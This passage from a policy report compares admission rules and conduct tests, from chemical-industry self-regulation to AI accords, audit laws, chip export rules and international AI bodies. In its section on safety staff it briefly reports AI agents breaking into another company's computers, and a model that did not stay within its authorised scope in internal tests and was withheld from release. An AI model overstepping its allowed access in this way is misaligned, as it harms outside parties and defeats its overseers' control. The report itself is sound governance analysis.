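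The institute is still useful alongside the regulator. Engineers from other plants may notice bad habits that break no rule, and managers may speak more freely to them than to officials who can fine the company. The institute keeps its reports from the public to protect that frankness. This gives up some outside scrutiny for better information, which is easier to justify when a public agency also inspects the plants.

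### Lobbying for one treaty and against another

Supporters of open admission expect firms to join the domestic groups that keep a country compliant. Their best example is the American chemical industry's support for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty requires member countries to stop trading certain chemicals, including some with ordinary commercial uses, with countries outside it. The association that ran Responsible Care estimated that its companies could lose up to $600 million a year in export sales if the United States failed to ratify. It lobbied for ratification even though those companies would have to declare their activities and admit inspectors. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, five days before it came into force.

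The threatened sales were only about 1 percent of the industry's roughly $60 billion in annual exports, so they can't fully explain its position. The companies had also advised the negotiators on how inspectors could check a plant without learning trade secrets, and they didn't want the public to associate them with nerve gas. The Senate had other reasons to approve, including the support of senior military officers, but an industry that might have opposed inspections was asking for them.

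As in Australia's dispute over the NPT, these supporters existed before their country joined. The treaty's trade rules gave them a reason to speak up. An open treaty can therefore use trade restrictions to win support from firms in countries that have not yet joined, if enough of their trading partners belong. A supplier group could do the same by giving exporters in member countries easier licences.

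The industry's support did not guarantee full compliance. When Congress passed a law in 1998 to carry out the treaty, it let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. Companies that want access to export markets need their country to remain a member in good standing, but they don't necessarily want thorough inspections.

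American drug companies took the opposite side over the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty had no inspectors, and from 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The companies' trade association opposed routine visits because it feared that inspectors could carry away secrets about microbes and production methods, which were worth far more than the cost of hosting a visit. It was more willing to accept investigations of specific, well-founded suspicions. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. The government took one of its arguments from the industry, but officials had doubts of their own.

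Drug companies had little to gain from the protocol. They could already sell abroad, and their country already belonged to the convention, so rejecting the new inspections would not make them outsiders. They also had less need to improve their reputation. Nash explains that they had no plans for an environmental code like Responsible Care, because people who recover after taking a medicine see the industry's benefits for themselves. Once a country has joined a treaty with weak rules, its firms may defend their existing membership and resist stricter ones.

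### Penalties that a firm can't escape by leaving

The programmes differ both in how they check their members and in what a poor performer stands to lose:

| Body | Outside checks | Main pressure on poor performers | Evidence on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | None required | Criticism from other members | No fall in pollution, but fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Compulsory certification | Loss of certification or membership | No detectable effect from certification |
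| ISO 14001 | Audits of certified sites | Loss of the certificate and perhaps of customers | Larger cuts in emissions |
| Chemical distributors' code | Compulsory audits | Expulsion and perhaps loss of suppliers | Not measured |
| Nuclear operators' institute | Inspection by peers | Higher premiums and action by the regulator | Probably safer, but no outsiders for comparison |

Both ISO 14001 and the later version of Responsible Care had audits, so audits alone don't explain why some programmes changed conduct and others didn't. Most penalties still depend on them, because an insurer can't charge a careless operator more, and an association can't fairly expel it, without reliable information about its plants. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, one of the two researchers who first tested Responsible Care, later listed impartial evaluation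 among the features of effective programmes, along with coercion from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation.

The power to expel helps only if the firm needs to belong. Distributors had to consider whether manufacturers would still deal with them, whereas a chemical company that left Responsible Care kept its plants, its permits and most of its customers. Shared liability instead gives good operators a reason to watch bad ones. The chemical companies' shared reputation gave them some reason to do this, but each could hope that the others would do the work. A public regulator adds the only penalty in the table that still applies after a firm leaves the association. None of this research isolates the regulator's contribution, and the nuclear case, the best evidence for it, is also the hardest to test.

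Expulsion is also open to abuse when the members are competitors. Robert Pitofsky, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, warns in *Self-Regulation and Antitrust* that companies can use self-regulation to damage rivals they fear they can't beat in the market. Courts will not accept a programme designed to keep out innovative competitors. Established firms might set a safety standard that only their own equipment can meet, which would turn a test of conduct into something close to a test of identity. Pitofsky recommends clear and fair procedures to prevent this. If an independent auditor applied a published standard, a refusal would be easier to defend and a rejected company would know what it had to change.

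## AI developers: who is admitted and what they must show

An AI developer that wants a reputation for care can sign the European Union's code of practice or seek to join an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum. Six American companies have also signed an accord with President Donald Trump. All three arrangements are voluntary, and none makes a company prove its safety record to an outside examiner before it joins. In early December 2026 they compared as follows:

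| | EU code of practice | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | A signed form | Builds advanced models and shows a commitment to safety | None published |
| Who checks conduct | The EU's AI Office | No outside body | An auditor that each company hires |
| What joining brings | Easier proof of legal compliance | Shared information about risks | Public credit and a say in standards |
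| Penalty for a breach | Closer scrutiny, and fines if the company also breaks the law | None published | None in law |

### A code that anyone can sign

The EU's AI Act applies to every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe. These models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. The companies must document their models and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Those with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Following the code of practice published in July 2025 is one way to meet these duties.

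Admission is almost completely open. Any provider can join by having a senior executive sign a form and emailing it to the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Nobody examines the provider's record first, and a provider can withdraw at any time. The AI Office also said it would be patient with companies that could not carry out every measure at once and would treat them as acting in good faith.

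The AI Office supervises companies that have signed the code of practice mainly by checking whether they follow it. Companies that have not signed must show in other ways that they obey the AI Act, for instance by comparing their own measures with those in the code, and they can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

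Euronews (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. None of the best-known Chinese developers was on the list, although they can sign the code.

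Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code of practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta must still obey the Act. Suppose that obeying it costs a company 10 whether or not it signs the code, that extra inquiries cost a non-signatory another 3, and that the code's additional measures cost a signatory another 2. The company saves 1 by signing. If the additional measures cost 5, it saves 2 by not signing, but it still has to spend the 10. An AI company that refuses the code mainly gives up a convenient way to prove that it obeys the law, whereas a chemical company that stayed out of Responsible Care escaped the programme's obligations.

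Early signatories also have less power to weaken the code than early members of a supplier group have to weaken its control list. The AI Office reviews the code at least every two years and invites signatories to sign any new version. A company can refuse to sign a stricter version but cannot veto it. It could still press for lenient interpretations in the taskforce where signatories and the AI Office discuss how to apply the code.

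### The Forum and the accord

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. They said they would admit organisations that developed and deployed frontier models (the most capable ones), showed a strong commitment to the safety of those models, and were willing to contribute to joint work. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

The commitment to safety is a test of conduct, though the founders didn't specify what would satisfy it. Members must also build frontier models; the Nuclear Suppliers Group similarly considers whether a candidate can supply the listed goods. This requirement keeps the discussion among companies with the same problems. However, it also means that a careful developer of smaller models has to build a more powerful one before it can join, and encouraging that seems at odds with the body's safety purpose.

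The six companies that signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page text. Each company promises to:

1. monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking;
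2. give an internal team the job of checking these controls and fixing problems;
3. work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the work.

The text of the "super intelligence" accord contains no test that a company must pass to sign. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft and Amazon both belong to the Frontier Model Forum and have signed the EU code, so the list of signatories is a poor guide to which companies take safety seriously.

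Each company can choose its own auditor because the accord sets up neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. In early December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They gave themselves until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for internal controls in place. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies settle what the controls must achieve.

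Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Breaking it could still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that publicly promises an audit and never arranges one may be easier to accuse of deception than one that promised nothing. This risk could make signatories more honest, but it could also deter cautious companies from signing.

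The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which gives their competitors a reason to worry. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns of antitrust problems and notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has separately warned companies against using safety concerns to win regulations that act as a "moat" against rivals.

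Smaller developers had a related complaint about a different federal scheme. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary process for examining frontier models before their release, but the government kept the framework confidential. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported the smaller companies' discontent in August. A month later, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the president to publish it. A small developer that hasn't seen the rules can't estimate its chance of meeting them or the burden of doing so, so it has little to work towards even if the standard is strict and sensible.

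### Did companies keep their 2023 promises?

In July 2023, seven AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden White House on testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had done by the end of 2024.

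The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report security flaws. Two of them independently scored each company on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two sets of scores initially matched in 363 of 480 cases, or about 76 percent. The disagreements arose partly because the White House had worded some promises vaguely. The team counted only evidence the company itself had published, so a low score can mean the company did little or disclosed little.

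The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it. The average there was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. These scores may be low partly because companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail. But all sixteen companies had reported what their models could do, and that information also helps them sell the models.

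The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45. Both groups had had more than fifteen months to act, so the extra two months are unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would make the gap a result of screening. The White House also chose which companies to invite first, so the early group reflects its judgement of which companies mattered as well as their willingness to sign.

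Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent and all other companies 41. This adds little to the comparison by signing date, because the Forum's six members are six of the seven early signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37 percent, below the average for the companies that signed in September. One company is limited evidence, but its score doesn't support the idea that signing early improves conduct by itself. The Forum may have helped its members by publishing guidance and giving them a place to exchange information about risks. But its members are also large developers with the staff to write safety reports, and some of the promises made little sense for companies that mainly use other firms' models.

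The study has no scores from before the companies made their promises. The promises added 4 points if the first seven companies would have scored 65 percent without signing, but 24 points if they would have scored 45 percent. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have changed since signing, which would help distinguish between these cases. The current evidence better supports screening as the explanation for the gap between early and later signatories, but it does not show whether signing also improved both groups.

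### Whether safety staff can stop a breach

The accord requires every signatory to make a team responsible for checking its controls. If the argument for open admission is right, these people will acquire a stake in compliance and defend it when their leaders consider a breach. Safety staff work with the models, so they may be much more likely to discover a breach than a treaty official who never sees a weapons laboratory. But they will find it hard to impose a penalty, because they would be penalising their own employers.

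Anthropic and OpenAI employed safety researchers well before the White House commitments of July 2023, so the commitments can't have created that constituency. They could still have strengthened it, since companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues found public evidence of this at only two companies, Google and Inflection, which had made safety assessments part of their pre-launch process.

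OpenAI's history gives several reasons for doubt. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team studying how to control AI systems more capable than people. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The promised budget had not given the team influence over the company's priorities.

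In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Many employees also had money at stake in a pending sale of their shares. The board had not accused Altman of a particular breach of safety rules, so this isn't a direct test of the argument. But it suggests that employees can support their leader and the company's growth as readily as its safety rules, and that a board's formal power to dismiss an executive may have little effect if the staff side with him.

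Even at Anthropic, whose founders presented it as a company devoted to safety, safety staff can appeal to an internal rule only while the leaders leave it in place. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Because the company changed the rule openly, it did not have to break it. Outsiders don't know whether the safety staff opposed the change. Some may have thought that pausing alone would give the lead to a less careful company. Kaplow found a similar pattern among members of the NPT, who were more likely to pursue weapons when others were breaking the treaty.

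Companies have also held models back. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Somebody inside the company had to run those tests and report the bad results, and its leaders gave up a product launch because of them.

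This is the best evidence from the AI industry for the argument, although it doesn't isolate the staff's influence. The pause came after agents had attacked another company, and by the time OpenAI shelved the model, it also faced a Senate inquiry and the prospect of new laws. Although the staff supplied the information, the penalty may have come largely from outside the company.

Evaluators from outside organisations might be more independent, since they don't rely on the company for promotion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having such evaluators work inside it, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both pledges date from September 2026, and no embedded evaluator is yet known to have stopped a release. The evaluators' power will depend on whether they can publish what they find, who can dismiss them,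 and whether they can take a problem to a regulator, as the nuclear operators' institute can.

A law can also strengthen employees' position. Illinois will require large frontier developers to run an anonymous reporting process, give the reporting employee monthly updates, and send quarterly summaries to officers and directors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that employees may use a hotline run by the state's attorney general. Directors who have received these summaries can't easily claim ignorance after an accident. Employees still have no power to delay a release, but their warnings become harder to suppress.

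### Audits that a developer can't decline

The Illinois law also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether they obey the law and whether their internal controls work, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The law also sets rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publishing the results.

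This requirement is more like a condition for doing business than an admission rule, since a company can't avoid it by declining to join anything. A developer can enter the market without being tested, but it has to keep showing evidence of its conduct to stay there. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work.

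The audits' effect will depend on what they measure. Each developer writes its own safety framework, which must cover subjects such as catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the internal use of its models. A company with an undemanding framework may therefore pass more easily than one that sets itself strict limits. Responsible Care had a similar problem, because its auditors checked that plans existed without judging their quality. Publishing the frameworks helps, because customers and researchers can compare them.

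Illinois's penalties are small for the largest companies. Carahsoft, a technology supplier, lists civil fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 80 minutes. The EU's AI Act would allow a maximum fine of $600 million for the same company. A bad audit in Illinois will therefore matter mainly if it frightens customers, insurers or investors, or gives another regulator a reason to act.

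Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that legislators amended the bill to meet concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of trade secrets. Anthropic's interest in a clear standard could fit the prediction that firms come to defend compliance, but a company can also use such negotiations to lighten its own obligations.

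In October 2026, California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. This is a form of conditional admission for auditors. An auditor that wants the work has reason to acquire the required skills first, and if the state can withdraw its validation, the auditor also has reason not to approve everything its clients do. A small developer outside the audit laws could still hire a validated auditor and show customers the result. It could not use the White House accord in the same way, because the accord offers outsiders no recognised standard to meet.

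### Chips for trusted buyers

Developers need thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model, so access to these chips is a more valuable reward than a place on a list of signatories. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses their export. In 2024 it extended its validated end-user programme, which is for trusted buyers, to foreign data centres. An approved data centre could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Officials considered the applicant's past compliance with export controls, its ability to follow the programme's conditions and its willingness to accept visits.

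A buyer could therefore earn easier access through its conduct and later lose it. The AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation, would have limited how many chips some approved buyers could receive in each country. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*. In November 2026 the administration formally repealed the rule and ended the validated end-user programme for data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

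The new rule still allows some conditional access. It requires licences for chips going to the United Arab Emirates but exempts deals that involve only preapproved organisations. Chip designers can also seek individual approval, which makes it easier for factories to supply them. A second category, the "authorised" designer, depends on where a company has its headquarters. Designers in Israel, for example, don't qualify however well they check their customers, so they face immediate disruption unless they already have individual approval.

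### The headquarters test of November 2026

The same rule restricts the computing power that Chinese companies can rent. The United States already required a licence to sell them advanced chips anywhere in the world, but they could use such chips remotely through data centres in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under US arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran.

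The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed adjusted for the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 16,000, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s. The limit applies to the combined total of all linked data centres, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that it also covers access through intermediaries. Computing used only to recommend products or content to customers is exempt.

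This test depends on a developer's identity, so a Chinese developer could sign the EU code, publish its risk assessments and hire a respected auditor, and its supplier would still need a licence. An American developer with a worse record could rent the same machines with no licence required. The Chinese company could try to avoid the requirement by moving its headquarters and ownership abroad, but officials may also ask who controls it, and the move would not make its models safer.

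Officials will review licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), so a company's conduct could in principle influence a decision. But there is no published standard that a developer could meet to earn a licence. It therefore has more reason to buy Chinese chips, keep its rentals below the limit or look for a supplier that makes few checks than to try to qualify for one.

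The rule is easier to defend as a way of denying computing power to a rival state. A Chinese company's good record might not reassure the United States if the Chinese government could later order the company to hand over its models. On that view, neither an audit nor a test of the company's conduct would address the main worry. But under the rule, the United States gives up a possible means of persuading Chinese developers to improve their safety practices.

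Data centres in other countries have reason to change their conduct, because they can keep buying American chips if they check who owns and controls their customers and share enough of that information with their suppliers. If a data centre won't provide the information, the supplier must assume that the chips are going to a prohibited use. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that data centres already serving restricted companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. However, a Chinese developer that rents from a data centre in Malaysia can't gain access by improving its own safety record.

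## International AI bodies: whom to admit and on what terms

Under its chip rule, the United States judges a Chinese developer by where it has its headquarters. Governments that set up international AI bodies must also decide what to judge states by. As of the end of 2026, none of the four groupings below is known to require a state to prove that it controls dangerous AI before joining.

| Grouping | Who belongs | What decides entry | Type of rule |
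|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding signatories, including China and Russia | Signing the founding agreement | Open, at least for founders |
| Pax Silica | The United States and its partners in the chip supply chain | Being a trusted partner | Identity test |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten members at its launch, without China | Shared values and technical work to contribute | Mainly an identity test |
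| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Being a leading AI power | Identity test |

### An organisation that almost anyone could found

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more governments signed at the end of July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Iran, Sudan, Vietnam and Georgia among them. By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

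The official summary of the agreement in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It mentions no condition for joining. Founders apparently faced no test of values or past conduct, since Iran signed after the IAEA's board had found it in breach of its nuclear safeguards obligations. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, has also called on the United States, China's main rival, to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

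Admission to WAICO is clearly open for its founders, but later applicants may face different terms. The United Nations, for instance, admitted its original members by signature but requires every later candidate to win a vote.

Open admission currently carries little risk for WAICO because its stated aims require members to restrict very little. Many members want more access to AI. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iranian officials called for affordable computing power and AI models for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. If WAICO began distributing advanced chips or confidential methods for testing dangerous models, its members would have much more reason to care who else had joined.

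### What fifteen AI instruments ask of their members

The most systematic comparison of entry rules is Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, which coded fifteen international AI instruments from their public documents. It predates WAICO's founding agreement by a month and used only the proposed design for that organization. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They classed four instruments as open to every state, four as limited to states with shared values, three as regional, three as clubs, and one, the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), as limited by capability.

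None of these labels refers to how well a state controls dangerous AI, but the coding scheme had no category for a test of this. Still, the categories reflect how AI bodies describe their own members, mostly by values, region or sovereignty.

Guey and colleagues also scored how strongly each instrument emphasises certain principles, from 0 to 1, and combined the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

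WAICO's proposed design scored +2 and the network of safety institutes −1. In general, the bodies that screened members by values put more weight on rights and safety, while those open to all put more weight on development. Openness may not have caused this difference. Governments that want help with development have good reason to found an open body, and governments that already agree on safety can easily form a body among themselves.

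The list of founders offers an early test of the study's three predictions. The study predicted that members would come mainly from developing countries, and they did. It predicted no political condition for entry, and none is apparent. It also predicted little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, founded in 2020 by governments that professed shared democratic values. Brazil and Serbia belong to both bodies, so some governments evidently see no conflict between the two.

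### Pax Silica and the safety institutes

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel to secure the chips, minerals, energy and other supplies that AI depends on. On 15 November 2026 these six countries, joined by Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. VOA reports that they promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The Netherlands would be an important addition because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

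Partners don't have to be democracies, since Qatar and the UAE are monarchies. The partners share a useful place in the supply chain and good relations with Washington. The State Department said at the launch that the initiative did not aim to isolate any country, but it did aim to reduce reliance on suppliers that could use their position to coerce others. A better safety record would not remove that concern about China, much as better export laws would not have got the Soviet Union into CoCom. China's foreign ministry responded to the November declaration by objecting to closed groupings and ideological divisions.

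Partnership doesn't guarantee a country access to chips. The American chip rule of November 2026 requires licences for many shipments to the UAE, so Washington evidently still wants to check individual buyers, even in a partner country.

The international network of AI safety institutes does more technical work. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The United States launched the network in November 2024 with Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Its members have run joint tests of AI models, so admitting a new institute could mean showing it how the others look for dangerous abilities. Guey and colleagues class the network as limited to states with shared values, a condition a government can fail to meet even if its institute is excellent.

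### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that each country warn the other about serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls. Five days later, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for such warnings. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, and Beijing called them an AI dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are otherwise nearly identical in content.

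By mid-November the channel was still not working. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the governments relied on direct contact between senior officials. They had not said publicly how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

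After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent first said it covered "any military decisions" and then said it covered "major military actions". An AI system that picks targets for a small drone strike might break the first version but not the second. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

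Trump gave mixed signals about going further. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that he said both leaders wanted regulations. The same day, he told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

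The talks are useful because they bring together the two governments whose companies lead the field. But neither government had to meet any conditions to take part, and a spoken understanding gives officials on each side little to defend at home, because no ministry has to report on it and no legislature has approved it.

### Kazakhstan and the demand to choose

Kazakhstan signed WAICO's founding agreement in July. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said at the launch that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan has reportedly joined Pax Silica as well, and the United States has reportedly told governments to choose between the two. Both reports need some caution, because Kazakhstan did not sign Pax Silica's November declaration and the press accounts of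 that text describe no ban on joining WAICO. The US demand may be diplomatic pressure rather than a formal condition of entry.

A government can meet such a demand by leaving WAICO, so it isn't purely a test of identity. But the demand concerns which countries a state associates with rather than its control of AI, so Kazakhstan, for example, could comply without inspecting any data centres.

It could also use up rewards that might have paid for better controls. Suppose that partnership with the United States is worth 6 to Kazakhstan, that WAICO is worth 3, and that strict checks on its data centres would be a burden of 4:

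| What Washington asks for | What Kazakhstan gives up | Its gain from accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Strict checks | 4 | 2 |
| Leaving WAICO | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 7 | −1 |

Kazakhstan would accept either demand alone but not both. If Washington insists on loyalty, it gets loyalty and no checks.

There is a reasonable case for the demand, since a country that belongs to both groups might pass American technology to China through its government or a local company. But checks on buyers and data centres address that danger more directly, and they would also catch leaks from countries that had never joined WAICO. Kazakhstan is used to partial positions. It belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but adheres to the missile regime without being a member, and it hosts a reserve of reactor fuel for the IAEA. A state that both the United States and China will talk to could be useful for relaying incident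 warnings while the channel between them is not working.

### Four proposals for stricter terms

Researchers have proposed several treaties that would ask much more of states than the existing groupings do:

| Proposal | What a state must show | Who verifies it | What the state gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of jurisdictions | That its rules for civilian AI meet international standards | A new international AI organisation | Trade in AI products, and possibly chips |
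| Secure Chips Agreement | That it has a certified system for regulating frontier AI | An international AI agency | The right to import advanced chips |
| MIRI draft agreement | That it keeps to limits on training and research | Monitors who track chips and their use | Restraint by other members, and access to chips for permitted work |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | That its large training projects pass audits | The network of AI safety institutes | Assurance that others will also pause if the danger is too great |

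Robert Trager and colleagues made the first proposal in 2023. Their proposed organisation would certify countries and leave each government to supervise its own companies. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to export chips to it. The proposal draws on aviation and shipping bodies and on the Financial Action Task Force, which puts similar pressure on governments that fail to curb money laundering. A bank can see which country a payment comes from, but a customs officer would have more trouble telling whether the designer of an imported car part had used AI from an uncertified country.

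Haydn Belfield's 2025 proposal for a Secure Chips Agreement would apply pressure through access to hardware, which officials can see and count. A state could import advanced chips only if it had a certified system of frontier AI regulation. Admission would be conditional, with access to chips as the reward, and a country such as Kazakhstan would know how to qualify, whatever other groups it belonged to.

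The United States might not pass either test. At the end of 2026 its federal government relies mainly on a voluntary accord with six companies, while the binding audit rules come from individual states such as Illinois. An international agency that refused to certify the United States would be unlikely to get American chip designers to follow its decisions. If it certified the United States anyway, other candidates would conclude that the standard depended on power, as many governments did after India's nuclear exemption.

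Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, published their draft agreement in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require owners to keep any cluster equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s, each performing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need this long to reach the ban:

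10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

The gap between the two thresholds gives monitors time to notice if someone is combining small clusters. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and other states could join by accepting the limits. Outsiders would lose access to chips and could face stronger measures if they pursued the banned work. If Verdier's model of the NPT is right, some states would join only to escape this treatment, so the agreement would need better inspections and heavier penalties for members.

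In the conditional AI safety treaty, which the Existential Risk Observatory in the Netherlands has promoted since 2024, "conditional" refers to when members must stop training, not to how states join. Auditors would examine models above a set amount of computation, along with their security and the developer's management, and the AI safety institutes could order a pause. But the institutes in the existing network come from the United States and its partners, and China is unlikely to let them halt a Chinese project unless a Chinese institute has a similar role. The network would therefore have to decide whether to admit a Chinese institute before the treaty could work.

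### The limits of chips as a reward

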